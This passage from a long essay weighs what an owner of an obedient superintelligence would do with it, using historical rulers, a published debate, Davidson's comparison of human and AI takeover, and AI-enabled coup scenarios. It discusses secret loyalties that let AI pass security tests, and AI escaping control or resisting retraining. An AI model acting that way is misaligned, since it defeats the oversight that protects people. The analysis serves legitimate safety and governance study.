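They also found no unusual change in armed conflict after leaders died, which does not fit easily with the research on leaders' backgrounds. Wars are rare enough that 57 deaths may be too few to reveal an effect. In later work on assassinations, described by Kellogg School of Management (2008), the two economists found that countries on average made lasting moves towards democracy after an autocrat was killed, and that assassinations could affect the intensity of small conflicts.

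Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, tested the growth result differently. They shuffled the order in which each country's leaders had served, keeping each leader's years together, and checked whether the real order explained growth better than the shuffled ones. The real order did better than all but 3 of 1,000 shuffles. They estimate that differences between leaders account for about 24 percent of the variation in growth within countries. Like Jones and Olken, they found little evidence of an effect in democracies. This may be because democracies choose leaders of more similar quality, so replacing one changes less.

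Evidence that leaders matter does not show which of them are good. Average growth during a leader's time in office is usually an unreliable guide. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated the contribution of 650 leaders who had held office for at least three years, and for 93 percent of them they could not distinguish it from zero. Judging leaders by average growth produced larger errors than assuming that every leader was equally good. Jones and Olken report that China's economy grew by 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent a year after his death. Blaming Mao for the difference may be fair, but only because of everything else known about his policies.

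Autocrats were no more common among the few leaders with clear effects, even though they seem to differ more from one another. Growth in autocracies is so erratic that it hides the ruler's contribution. Rulers are therefore especially hard to judge by results, even afterwards, in the places where the choice of ruler matters most.

### Which way the evidence leans

Historians and biographers write mostly about rulers who did something dramatic and seldom about those who wanted little, so famous cases make goals without limit look more common than they are. Bhutan's king is famous for the opposite reason, and he may be just as unusual. Lists of billionaires similarly make the rich look less generous than they are, because someone who gives away nearly everything, as Feeney did, drops off the list.

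But debt, rival armies and old age stopped many of these people before anyone could see whether their goals would have levelled off, so the cases probably understate how much some of them would have wanted with greater means.

People who fight their way to wealth or power probably care more about control than most, so the lives of Mao, Musk and Carnegie exaggerate what an average person would want with the same resources. Hereditary rulers are a partial check because they didn't have to compete for the job. Many of them still fought constantly, though their families had raised them to do it. When Jones and Olken divided the autocrats they studied by how they had gained office, one of two statistical tests showed effects on economic growth only among those who had seized power. The other test was much less conclusive, and each group had only 13 leaders. This selection bias matters less if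 the person who ends up commanding a powerful AI has also fought for the position.

Partisan records can make people look better or worse than they were, depending on who kept the records. Rulers in office tend to hide the harm they do. Mao's officials intercepted letters about starvation, and the Crown Domain published no accounts. Opponents have reason to make things look worse. OpenAI, for example, chose which of Musk's emails to publish while he was suing it. People's own accounts of their motives usually make them seem more generous, as the Giving Pledge letters probably do. Statements that embarrass their source, such as Frederick's admission that he had wanted fame or the findings of Leopold's own commission, deserve more trust.

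Hindsight makes all of these lives look more predictable than they were. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, first published in 1975), students read short descriptions of obscure events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Only some were told how the event had supposedly ended. Those who weren't told gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those told that the British had won thought it had been 57 percent likely based on the description alone. In all 24 such comparisons, students rated an ending as more likely if they had been told it happened, even when it hadn't. Being told the ending also changed which facts in the description they thought had mattered. When Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they didn't know the ending, they couldn't fully ignore it.

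FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication of the original result, with 890 people, and two failures, although both failures seem to come from one Brazilian study of 431 people. If the original result is about right, knowing an outcome roughly doubles the odds that people give it. Suppose it now seems 60 percent likely that a careful reader in mid-1740 would have expected Frederick to start a war of conquest. Those odds are 3 to 2. Halving them gives 3 to 4, or about 43 percent, so the same reader would have thought a war of conquest slightly less likely than not.

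## Would an obedient AI change how its owner uses power?

None of these rulers or rich people had a servant more capable than any minister and with no ambitions of its own. Such a servant might have changed how they behaved, so their lives may be a poor guide to how the owner of an obedient AI would behave. Seth Herd, who expects a large change for the better, debated this in August 2026 with a writer who uses the name cousin_it. They exchanged drafts privately for about a month, revising them to answer each other, and still disagreed when they published the final versions. Both would prefer that nobody built a superintelligence, or that its makers gave it good values of its own. They disagreed about how dangerous it would be if it obeyed one person instead.

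### Herd's case for a secure owner

Herd thinks that competition for power makes people worse, and that secure power would make most of them better. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most people wish others more good than ill.
2. Competition, fear and bad information made past rulers behave worse than they otherwise would have. A king who lost his throne might also lose his life and his family.
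3. The owner of a loyal superintelligence with no rival would have nothing to fear, and would not need to take anything from anyone.
4. Making everyone else rich would cost the owner almost nothing.
5. The owner could learn the truth about anything by asking.
6. People's characters depend on their circumstances more than we usually suppose, so after decades or centuries in such good circumstances most owners would become better people.

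The argument doesn't depend on the claim about character. When a commenter doubted that an owner would reflect much, Herd replied that ordinary goodwill would be enough, because the owner would only have to tell the AI to make people's lives better.

Herd's main historical example is serfdom in late imperial Russia. He argues that nobles exploited their serfs mostly to live well, that few were sadists, and that some of the worst abuses happened when a noble faced ruin. They cared a little about their serfs, but not enough to give up income for them, whereas the owner of a superintelligence wouldn't have to give up any. Herd admits that he knows the period only from asking AI models about it, so the example helps explain his argument but is weak evidence for it.

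Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 percent if one powerful person controls a superintelligence for as long as they want. For the people most likely to gain control, he puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1 to 10 percent. Together, these estimates leave almost no probability for a merely poor future. Herd thinks such a future is unlikely to last because the owner would have to keep choosing it for centuries. An owner might make everyone celebrate him once a week for a thousand years, but most people would rather be remembered as a hero than a villain if both were equally easy.

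Herd isn't confident in these figures, and he calls the matter far too uncertain to bet the future on. A decent owner might never recognise that some AIs can suffer, or might stop culture from changing. Herd also concedes that leaders attract flatterers and avoid people who raise painful questions, and that an owner might order the AI to tell him what he wanted to hear.

Herd favours a single owner mainly because he thinks the alternative is worse. If many people each had an AI that could invent weapons or build a stronger AI, defence would have to beat attack in every field, and he expects the most ruthless to win. cousin_it replies that defences improve too, so someone else's AI could cure a virus made in a basement. Herd may be right about the danger of spreading such AI widely, but that wouldn't make a single owner any less dangerous.

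### cousin_it's reply

cousin_it argues that people with less power have usually fared worse as the gap between them and their rulers widened. He cites Leopold II, who treated Belgians far better than the Congolese. Herd would answer that Leopold needed labour to collect rubber. cousin_it therefore adds the Native Americans, whose labour the early United States hardly needed, and who lost their land anyway. He accepts that an owner might have land and resources to spare. But the owner might prefer to spend them on new beings that the AI had designed to please him.

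Even an owner who wanted to help people could impose his own idea of what was good for them. cousin_it gives as examples conversion therapy for gay people and the Soviet project of creating a new kind of human being. He doesn't expect a wise AI to prevent this, because rulers choose advisers who agree with them. With a flattering AI, the owner might gradually come to see other people as less important or less real.

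He also expects competition between several such owners to favour those who care least about ordinary people, because anything an owner spends on ordinary people can't go towards beating the others. Hoffman's model of war gives this some support, because when two evenly matched rulers can both raise troops more cheaply, they both use more troops and neither gains. Herd thinks such a contest would be short, and that even 1 percent of a rapidly growing economy would make everyone else richer than people have ever been. The argument about competition also doesn't apply to an owner who has already won.

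cousin_it cites a dispute between the US government and the AI company Anthropic as evidence that rulers want a yes-man. According to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), the Pentagon asked in January to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon refused to guarantee that it would not use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without a human decision. The dispute shows that a government wanted an AI that would not refuse its orders. It is much weaker evidence that the government wanted to hear comfortable falsehoods, because a government can demand obedience and still want accurate information.

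### How far goodwill extends

Herd is probably right that most people wish others well. People who received an unexpected $10,000 gave 17 percent of it to charity, and Dutch millionaires gave most of a small sum to a poorer stranger. Herd guesses that fewer than 1 percent of people are plain sadists, though he thinks they are more common among the powerful.

But people can want someone to suffer without being sadists. The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* includes a survey of 1,084 people. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, 11 to 14 percent of respondents said that if hell did not exist we should create it to punish evil people forever, that evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19 to 25 percent gave all three answers.

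The samples were small, about 180 people per country on average, and condemning imaginary evildoers in a questionnaire has no consequences. Many of these people might recoil if they had to watch. But 1 percent of humanity is about 80 million people. Someone who condemned evildoers but wished everyone else well would count as basically good by Herd's definition, and could still use a superintelligence to do something worse than any ruler has done.

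The rulers' goodwill was similarly uneven. Leopold gave much of his property to the Belgian nation but spent almost nothing on the Congolese. Bhutan's fourth king seems to have cared about his Buddhist subjects, but he let his officials drive out a sixth of the population. Even if an AI's owner felt goodwill towards people in general, that would not protect a group the owner feared or despised.

It also matters who would become an owner. Herd expects powerful people to be only modestly worse than average. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), thinks that someone who became a global dictator would be more likely than most people to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. Ideology adds to the risk. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* finds that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst mass killings since 1800, though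 its classification involves many judgement calls. Still, fanatics such as Mao clearly can win power, and they tend to see harming their enemies as a service to everyone else.

### Rulers with little to fear

European kings were often violent even when their thrones were safe, which does not fit well with the idea that fear made past rulers violent. From 1500 to 1790, the major monarchs of western Europe fought one another constantly, although none lost his throne through defeat in a foreign war. Frederick II invaded Silesia when nobody was threatening his throne. Leopold's throne in Belgium was not under threat either, and he did far more harm in the Congo, where nobody could check him.

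Herd can reply that none of these men was secure in his sense, because they all had rivals and could be murdered. This is a fair point about glory in particular. A king who wanted to be the greatest in Europe needed other kings to beat, and an owner without equals might soon lose interest in winning. Fear also explains some of what rulers did to their colleagues. Mao saw Peng Dehuai partly as a rival, and Mohammed bin Salman used a purge to remove a cousin who commanded troops. An owner whom nobody could overthrow would have less reason for such purges.

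But a safe person can still care a lot about what other people think. One commenter pointed out that many people today face little physical danger but still worry about their reputations. David Althaus, who writes about fanaticism, agrees that competition for status could become more common as scarcity recedes. Herd accepts that an owner might want admiration, and thinks the simplest way to earn it would be to treat people well. He adds that an owner could instead have the AI engineer everyone to think highly of him, and that this wouldn't necessarily be very harmful. Many people would consider being engineered this way one of the worst things anyone could do to them, even if it felt pleasant afterwards.

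The Swiss students who led other students were about as secure as anyone could be in an experiment, because their followers didn't know who they were and couldn't punish them. They still chose more selfishly as they gained power. But their selfish choices earned them money, which someone who already had everything would not need.

The best evidence for Herd is Bhutan's fourth king, who gave up nearly absolute power while he was popular and had no visible rival. He probably did so to forestall a revolution and to protect the country from an unwise successor. Those reasons would mostly disappear for the owner of a superintelligence if nobody could overthrow them and they never died. Freedom from fear would make some kinds of cruelty less likely, but it would also remove a good reason to share power.

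### Needing nobody's help

Past rulers needed other people's help. *Unconditional corrigibility is dangerous*, an essay against building AI that obeys any order, argues that a feudal king needed his lords and an industrial dictator needed his generals and industrialists, but a dictator with a sufficiently advanced AI would need nobody. In Bueno de Mesquita's theory, rulers govern well when they need many people's support, so such a dictator would feel no pressure to govern well.

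With no supporters to pay off and machines to do the work, such a dictator would also have less reason to plunder or to force people to work. But even the worst rulers needed thousands of people to carry out their orders, and some of those people could delay, refuse or warn the victims. An obedient AI would do none of these things, so replacing those people with it would remove one of the few protections against cruelty. This danger seems greater than the benefit, since an owner who doesn't need to harm people might still want to.

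Herd's claim about cheap generosity is more convincing. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar point in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth, and Alexander jokes that if a few AI magnates come to own nearly everything, everyone else will at worst own a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* makes the argument more seriously. If the economy grew a hundredfold, people with no savings would need only 1 percent of all wealth to stay as well off as they are now. If it grew a millionfold, they would need 0.0001 percent. Americans already redistribute about 2 percent of their income through charity and 25 percent through government.

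Billionaires give away 4 to 8 percent of their income, so most of them would probably pass this test, but Leopold would have failed it. The Congo's income from land rose more than a hundredfold in eleven years, to over 18 million francs. One percent of that, 180,000 francs, was more than the land revenue of 1890, and he still spent almost nothing on the people who lived there. He had debts in the early years, which an AI's owner would not, but even an owner without debts would find it easy to give away 1 percent only if he wanted to.

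Much of what people need from a ruler also costs nothing, yet rulers have withheld it. Bhutan's government refused to accept citizenship cards it had issued, and the Saudi authorities jailed women for demanding a right that the government was about to grant. Making generosity cheaper would therefore help most with food, housing and medicine, and much less with freedom or equal standing.

It is harder to say whether an owner would want other people around at all. In an online discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one participant argued that an uncaring dictator would replace people with AIs, because AIs could be funnier, friendlier and more attractive company. Another replied that once people are fed and safe, they mostly want some response from other humans, and that an imitation would not satisfy them. The second view is plausible for most people, but it offers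 limited comfort, because an owner who wanted others to love him or cower before him would need only a few thousand of the world's eight billion people.

### The truth on request

Herd thinks incompetence and ignorance have killed far more people under dictators than malice has. Mao's record supports this, since the famine, which he almost certainly did not want, killed many times more people than the Cultural Revolution, much of which he did want. Herd also mentions an official who promised Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev three times as much meat from his region. The official had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled later production, and he eventually killed himself. An AI would have exposed the plan in advance just by counting the cattle.

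Better information would therefore prevent many disasters that no ruler wanted, and of all the differences from the past, this one most clearly supports Herd's view. Better information would help less if the owner refused to listen. Mao purged Peng Dehuai for an accurate warning, and Leopold held on to the Congo after his own commission confirmed the abuses. Mao might have trusted an AI more than a defence minister with an army, but Leopold had no similar reason to distrust his commission.

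Herd doubts that a superintelligence would flatter its owner by accident, since anything that plans so well must be good at telling truth from fiction. So the owner would have to ask for flattery, and would remember having asked. Herd thinks the sort of person who seizes control would see asking for flattery as weakness.

The history of Grok suggests an easier route to the same result. When Elon Musk had its answers changed because he disliked them, he presumably thought he was correcting a biased model. An owner who disagrees with his AI will often believe that the AI is wrong, and after enough corrections it will share his opinions, even if he never asked for flattery. This would be harder with a superintelligence that could explain its reasons well, but an obedient one would still let him change it.

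Accurate information also helps an owner carry out bad aims, as it would have helped Mao to find his opponents.

### Centuries in comfort

If the AI could also stop its owner from ageing, Herd thinks the owner would have time to improve. He doubts that anyone can hold a grudge for centuries. He also expects the owner to hear people call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and to ask the AI whether they have a point.

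In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill treats death as a limit on bad rulers. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s and filling the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of himself. Such a regime might never end. But death also ends good reigns, as Prussians found when Frederick's successor greatly extended censorship. One objection, from the economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, is that immortality alone is far from enough to keep anyone's values stable. An owner who lived for a thousand years might change his mind many times. Still, no individual's bad rule has ever outlasted a human lifetime, and removing that limit seems worse than losing an occasional good ruler to death.

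Several commenters doubted that a comfortable owner would use the time to reflect. One argued that people usually start to examine their lives only when something feels wrong and entertainment and shopping have failed to cheer them up. A superintelligence could supply better distractions than anyone has ever had. The commenter gave the example of a three-year-old who got whatever they asked the AI for, but whose mind matured only if they asked for that too. The child would be unlikely to become a wise adult. Adults, unlike three-year-olds, have some idea of what they might be missing, but the rulers in these cases seldom tried to find it. MacAskill adds that people often improve their moral views because others press them to justify themselves, and a dictator need never meet anyone who disagrees.

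Herd's view also depends on people changing a good deal, which the cases support only modestly. Frederick, Carnegie and Musk changed their methods and priorities, but most of their aims lasted for decades. But none of them had centuries to change, or an adviser that could answer every question.

### Where reflection might lead

Suppose the owner does reflect, with the best possible advice. Herd expects most people to end up as roughly "libertarian utilitarians". He means they would want others to be free and happy, while keeping a large share of resources for their own projects. A commenter replied that a Christian might be equally sure that everyone would eventually worship God.

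In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that an AI could correct its owner's mistakes about facts and logic, but they doubt that this would bring different people to the same values. They were surprised by how many readers of their drafts believed that even a global dictator would probably work out what is good and pursue it. People now agree on goods such as health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to walkers who have gone only ten metres from the same spot. If two walkers' directions differ by 5 degrees, they are less than a metre apart after ten metres but almost 9 miles apart after 100 miles.

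Their main argument applies whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, those truths would probably strike most people as strange. An owner might avoid learning them, or might learn them and not want to act on them. If there are none, two people can reason without error from different starting points and reach very different conclusions. Even two people who agreed that only happiness matters could still disagree about which experiences are happiest and what kinds of mind should have them.

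Many people may not want open-ended reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to advance it, not whether it is mistaken. In another of their examples, someone is buying a partner a birthday present but suspects that years of earnest thought would persuade them to spend the money on strangers, and most people in that position would still buy the present.

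A single owner doesn't have to agree with anyone, but it matters whether everyone else could live with his conclusions. The argument against expecting agreement makes this less likely, since it implies that different owners would reach very different conclusions. An owner's conclusions would also depend heavily on how the AI's makers had trained it to give advice. An AI that kept pointing out contradictions might make its owner's views more consistent, while another might tell him, truthfully, that he would feel more fulfilled if he took up a religion. A fanatic might keep his views even after reflecting on them. In a discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one participant suggested that conquerors who want only power would be easier to persuade than fanatics, and would have no reason to make anyone suffer forever. Frederick was closer to this kind of conqueror than Mao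 was.

### Altering one's own mind

With advanced enough technology, the owner might be able to choose his own beliefs and desires. MacAskill thinks this could become possible first for minds running on computers, and later perhaps for people with ordinary brains. Someone could use the technology to become more patient or less vain. But a religious zealot could make himself permanently certain of his faith, and a party loyalist could make his loyalty permanent. Some communities might even pressure their members to do so. The result would be lock-in, a state of affairs that later people cannot change.

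Herd thinks an owner is unlikely to bind himself in this way, because he would be giving up freedom. That may be true of a cautious person, but someone who is sure he is right may see the freedom to change his mind as a danger.

One commenter argued that Herd's owner has a small chance each day of asking for help to become wiser, but might make some other request first. Suppose the chance of asking for wisdom is 1 in 10,000 each day. Over 200 years, he would be about 99.9 percent certain to ask. Now suppose there is also a 2 in 10,000 chance each day that he alters his mind so that he no longer wants to question himself. The chance that he asks for wisdom first is then only one in three, however long he lives. These figures are invented, but they show why a long life doesn't guarantee that someone will eventually choose well. The power to alter one's own mind makes both very good and very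 bad outcomes more likely. The bad ones are harder to reverse, because an owner who has made himself kinder can still reconsider, while one who has lost the wish to question himself would not want to.

The owner might also be able to design other people's minds. MacAskill expects a future dictator's subjects to mostly approve of him, because he would have had them made that way. He would not need secret police. He would also have no critics to call him a buffoon, and Herd expects that kind of criticism to be one of the things that improves him.

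### A human in control or an AI in control

People often favour obedient AI because they fear that an AI with goals of its own might take over the world. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson compares a person who uses AI to seize the world with an AI that seizes it for itself, and tentatively leans towards thinking the AI takeover would be less bad.

Davidson observes that current AI models are more patient, honest and unselfish than most people. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers can watch an AI closely during training and try to reward only good conduct. A person who seized the world would probably be more self-obsessed and ruthless than average. People also take revenge and sometimes enjoy cruelty, which seems less likely in an AI. Davidson agrees with Herd that a ruthless person might behave better once in power.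 Such people often harm others because it is useful to them, and it is less useful to someone who already rules the world.

An AI that takes over is not a typical AI either. Its developers did not intend it to take over, so something must have gone badly wrong. Davidson explains why this could reverse his conclusion. Suppose, using invented figures, that kindness averages 50 among people and 60 among AIs, but that AIs vary twice as much, with a standard deviation of 20 instead of 10. If only those below 30 ever seize power, the people who do so will average about 26 and the AIs about 21. The AIs that seize power would then be less kind than the people who do, even though AIs are kinder on average.

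Davidson doubts that the comparison works quite this way. Whether an AI seizes power may depend mainly on whether it respects laws and other people's decisions, and an AI could lack that respect while still caring about human welfare. But he expects developers to train future AIs increasingly on automated tasks that reward success more than kindness. An AI that got its goals from such training might use the world for something people would find worthless.

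Some readers objected that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human dictatorship to end in human extinction. One argued that very few people want everyone else dead, and that life under even a terrible dictator might later improve, whereas extinction is permanent. Another thought a dictator would care mostly about his surroundings and leave distant places alone, though people with strong ideologies have rarely been content to do that. Which outcome would be worse depends largely on how hard it is to give an AI good values. If developers mostly succeed, an AI that escaped their control might still treat people decently. If it is very hard, an AI's goals could be almost anything, and even a rather bad person would probably be safer, because they would probably want at least some other people alive.

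## Rules and institutions that would limit an AI loyal to one person

An AI could obey most of its owner's orders but refuse a few. Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules on what their models should refuse. Other proposals would give the AI good values of its own, divide control of it among several people, or let outsiders inspect AI companies. All of these measures would also limit a well-meaning owner, who might resent them.

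### Limits written into the AI

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes how the company wants its model, Claude, to behave, and is used in training. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it not to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, describes this encouragement to refuse as the most striking part of the document.

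Anthropic reasons that seizing power has always required many people's help and that obedient AI could replace those people, so it wants Claude to refuse to help, as some of them would have. To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude should ask whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or the press could still check the result, and whether the people involved are acting openly.

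These questions would have been useful in 1885. Belgium's parliament and the major powers had accepted Leopold II's rule over the Congo, so an AI that looked only at legal procedure would have helped him. Asking about courts and elections should have stopped it, because nobody in the Congo could check him.

In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI promises not to let anyone, including itself, use its models for mass surveillance or for "eroding participation in civic processes". This is less direct than Anthropic's approach of telling the model itself to refuse the company, because it is mainly a promise about what OpenAI will allow. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI explains its caution by saying that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for everyone.

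OpenAI promises that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never use system messages to deliberately make answers less objective. A similar promise at xAI might have prevented some of Musk's changes to Grok.

A company that can write such rules can also remove them. *The Enlightened Absolutists* objects that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces its own constitution, with no outside body to hold it to the text. Historians use the term in the essay's title for rulers such as Frederick II, who also published his principles and decided for himself when the exceptions applied. An essay in Lawfare adds that the word "constitution" gives a corporate product some of the authority of public law.

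Someone who took over Anthropic could therefore train a new Claude without the rule. That would take time and the help of engineers, some of whom might refuse or tell the press. The rule would therefore make a coup slower and riskier, but it would be less of an obstacle to an owner with his own engineers and plenty of time.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government rejected much narrower limits than these. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions, those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026),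 in which Judge Rita Lin decided one of the two resulting lawsuits.

Both were clauses in a contract. Anthropic could not see what officials asked the government's version of Claude to do, and it had no technical way to enforce the clauses.

On 24 February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but gave it three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, under a law Congress wrote to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems. Or he might declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned military contractors from doing business with it. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI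 made its own deal with the Pentagon hours later.

The government's best argument is about who should decide how the military uses AI. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, a senior official, said Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company is free to decline the government's business, but a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Anyone who worries about concentrated power should take this argument seriously, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company.

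Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough to decide whom to kill, and that surveillance laws were not written with AI's capabilities in mind. The company had never objected to a particular operation, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it and had not given it a fair chance to respond first. She doubted that officials really feared sabotage, partly because the day after Anthropic was formally designated a risk, Michael had emailed the company to say the two sides were "very close" to a contract. But she noted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes.

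On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in the second lawsuit, which was brought under a different law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that Claude posed a security risk in the Pentagon's systems. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

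*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

The dispute shows that a powerful customer may refuse even two restrictions that it calls understandable. It doesn't show that the government would also defy limits set by Congress, because the government was asking only for lawful uses. Anthropic kept its restrictions and lost the customer. Hegseth had told the company that other suppliers never raised such concerns. As long as that is true, no single company's limits can bind a government.

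### Values in place of obedience

A value-aligned AI would not need a list of forbidden orders. It would refuse to take the village's water even if nobody had written a rule about springs, and its owner could not turn it against everyone else.

The main objection to such an AI is that its makers might give it mistaken values and it might then resist correction. Leopold's commissioners, for example, condemned the hostage-taking but accepted forced labour. An AI built with their values would have freed the hostages but kept the labour tax, and if nobody could correct it, it might still be collecting that tax today.

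Anthropic's constitution is a compromise between the two kinds of alignment. The company wants Claude to act on good values, but puts a higher priority on its not undermining legitimate human efforts to correct it. Claude may refuse an order, but it should not lie, sabotage work or escape to avoid retraining or shutdown. If someone stole the model or seized the company by improper means, Claude should stop helping and become passive.

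Claude would not defend its values against whoever controlled its training. This makes mistakes in its values easier to fix, and an AI with mistaken values would be dangerous if nobody could retrain it. But letting one person retrain an AI is also dangerous if that person is bad. A company could reduce both dangers by requiring several people to approve any retraining.

### More than one principal

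The same requirement could apply to other dangerous orders, such as using force against people. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) proposes a looser version, in which companies share their most advanced systems with several stakeholders.

Suppose each candidate for control of a superintelligence has a 5 percent chance of being very bad, about the middle of Herd's range. If one person has sole control, the chance that a very bad person decides is 5 percent. If three unrelated people must all agree, the chance that all three are very bad is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. If any two of them can decide, the chance that at least two are very bad is about 0.7 percent.

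But people who gain power together usually have something in common. They may have risen through the same party or company, or share an ideology. Suppose there is some chance that the three are so alike that if one is very bad, all of them are, and that otherwise whether one is very bad doesn't depend on the others.

| Chance that the three are alike | Very bad people decide, if all three must agree | Very bad people decide, if two are enough |
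|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 percent | 0.7 percent |
| 20 percent | 1.0 percent | 1.6 percent |
| 50 percent | 2.5 percent | 2.9 percent |
| 100 percent | 5 percent | 5 percent |

Even a 20 percent chance of being alike makes the risk under unanimity about 80 times as high. Adding a fourth or fifth person of the same background would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from cases where everyone is alike. In one respect the figures somewhat overstate the risk, since three very bad people might want different bad things and fail to agree.

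Dependence among the members does as much damage as similarity. If one member can dismiss or frighten the other two, the group in effect has one principal, and the risk returns to 5 percent. Mao's colleagues on the Standing Committee and Mohammed bin Salman's relatives lost their say in this way. The parliaments that made a European monarch's ability matter less were harder to push aside, partly because kings needed them to raise taxes.

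Unanimity also lets one bad member block something good. Among three unrelated people, there is about a 14 percent chance that at least one is very bad, and that person could stop the others from releasing grain in a famine. Requiring unanimity would be safer for using force than for sending help. A group also does not protect people whom all its members fear or despise, such as the ethnic Nepalis in Bhutan.

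### Outside checks on developers

Davidson and his co-authors worry about coups, in which one person or a small group takes over a country. They describe three ways advanced AI could make a coup easier. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal only to them. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into AI systems, such as military robots that pass security tests but later obey that person instead of the army. Or a few officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a shorter version of the report, names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup.

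Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share access to their best AI so that no small group has it to itself. They also recommend that governments set principles for their own use of AI and supervise the leading companies more closely. Governments should also buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one developer's hidden loyalty can't affect every system.

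Governments would do much of this checking, but heads of state are among the people it is supposed to stop. A president who wanted personally loyal AI could use his supervisory powers to get it. Using several AI suppliers protects a government if one of them is disloyal, but also makes it easy to drop a supplier that refuses to follow an order.

An accusation of secret loyalty can also be a pretext. Michael's memo warned that Claude might contain "hidden biases or backdoors", which is close to what Davidson and colleagues fear. By the time Judge Lin ruled, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That clears Claude of being unusually risky, but it is not very reassuring about the other models, because auditors can't yet be sure of finding a deliberately hidden loyalty. Courts and legislatures could supervise some of this instead of the president,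 though the appeals court largely deferred to the Pentagon's judgement.

### Agreements to fund what many people value

Dividing power could also change what powerful people spend their money on. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* discusses things that many people want for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries, but that nobody wants enough to pay for alone.

The person in the first section who wanted monuments gave nothing, because a dollar of monuments was worth 1/(9 million) to them and a dollar for others was worth only 1/(10 million). Now suppose two such people have 1 billion dollars each and care about the same strangers. They agree that each will give a dollar whenever the other does. Each person's dollar now brings the strangers two dollars, worth 2/(10 million), which is more than a dollar of monuments. Neither cares more about strangers than before,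 but each keeps 5 million dollars and gives away 995 million.

The same agreement can work for much more selfish people if there are enough of them. In an example from Forethought, 10 billion people share 100 trillion dollars equally. Each wants some basic goods and, beyond those, values simulated copies of themselves 5 billion times as much as a good that everyone values a little.

| Who controls the 100 trillion dollars | Basic goods | Copies of themselves | The shared good |
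|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator | 400 dollars | the rest | nothing |
| 10 billion people with no agreement | 4 trillion | 96 trillion | nothing |
| 10 billion people with an agreement | 1 trillion | nothing | 99 trillion |

The dictator funds none of the shared good because there is nobody to make an agreement with. But dividing power is not enough without a way to enforce the agreement, since each person would rather keep their money while everyone else pays. Governments now solve this problem with taxes. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax people for causes they vote for. Voluntary contracts look harder to design. With advanced technology, someone might alter their mind so that they no longer valued the shared good and had no reason to pay for it.

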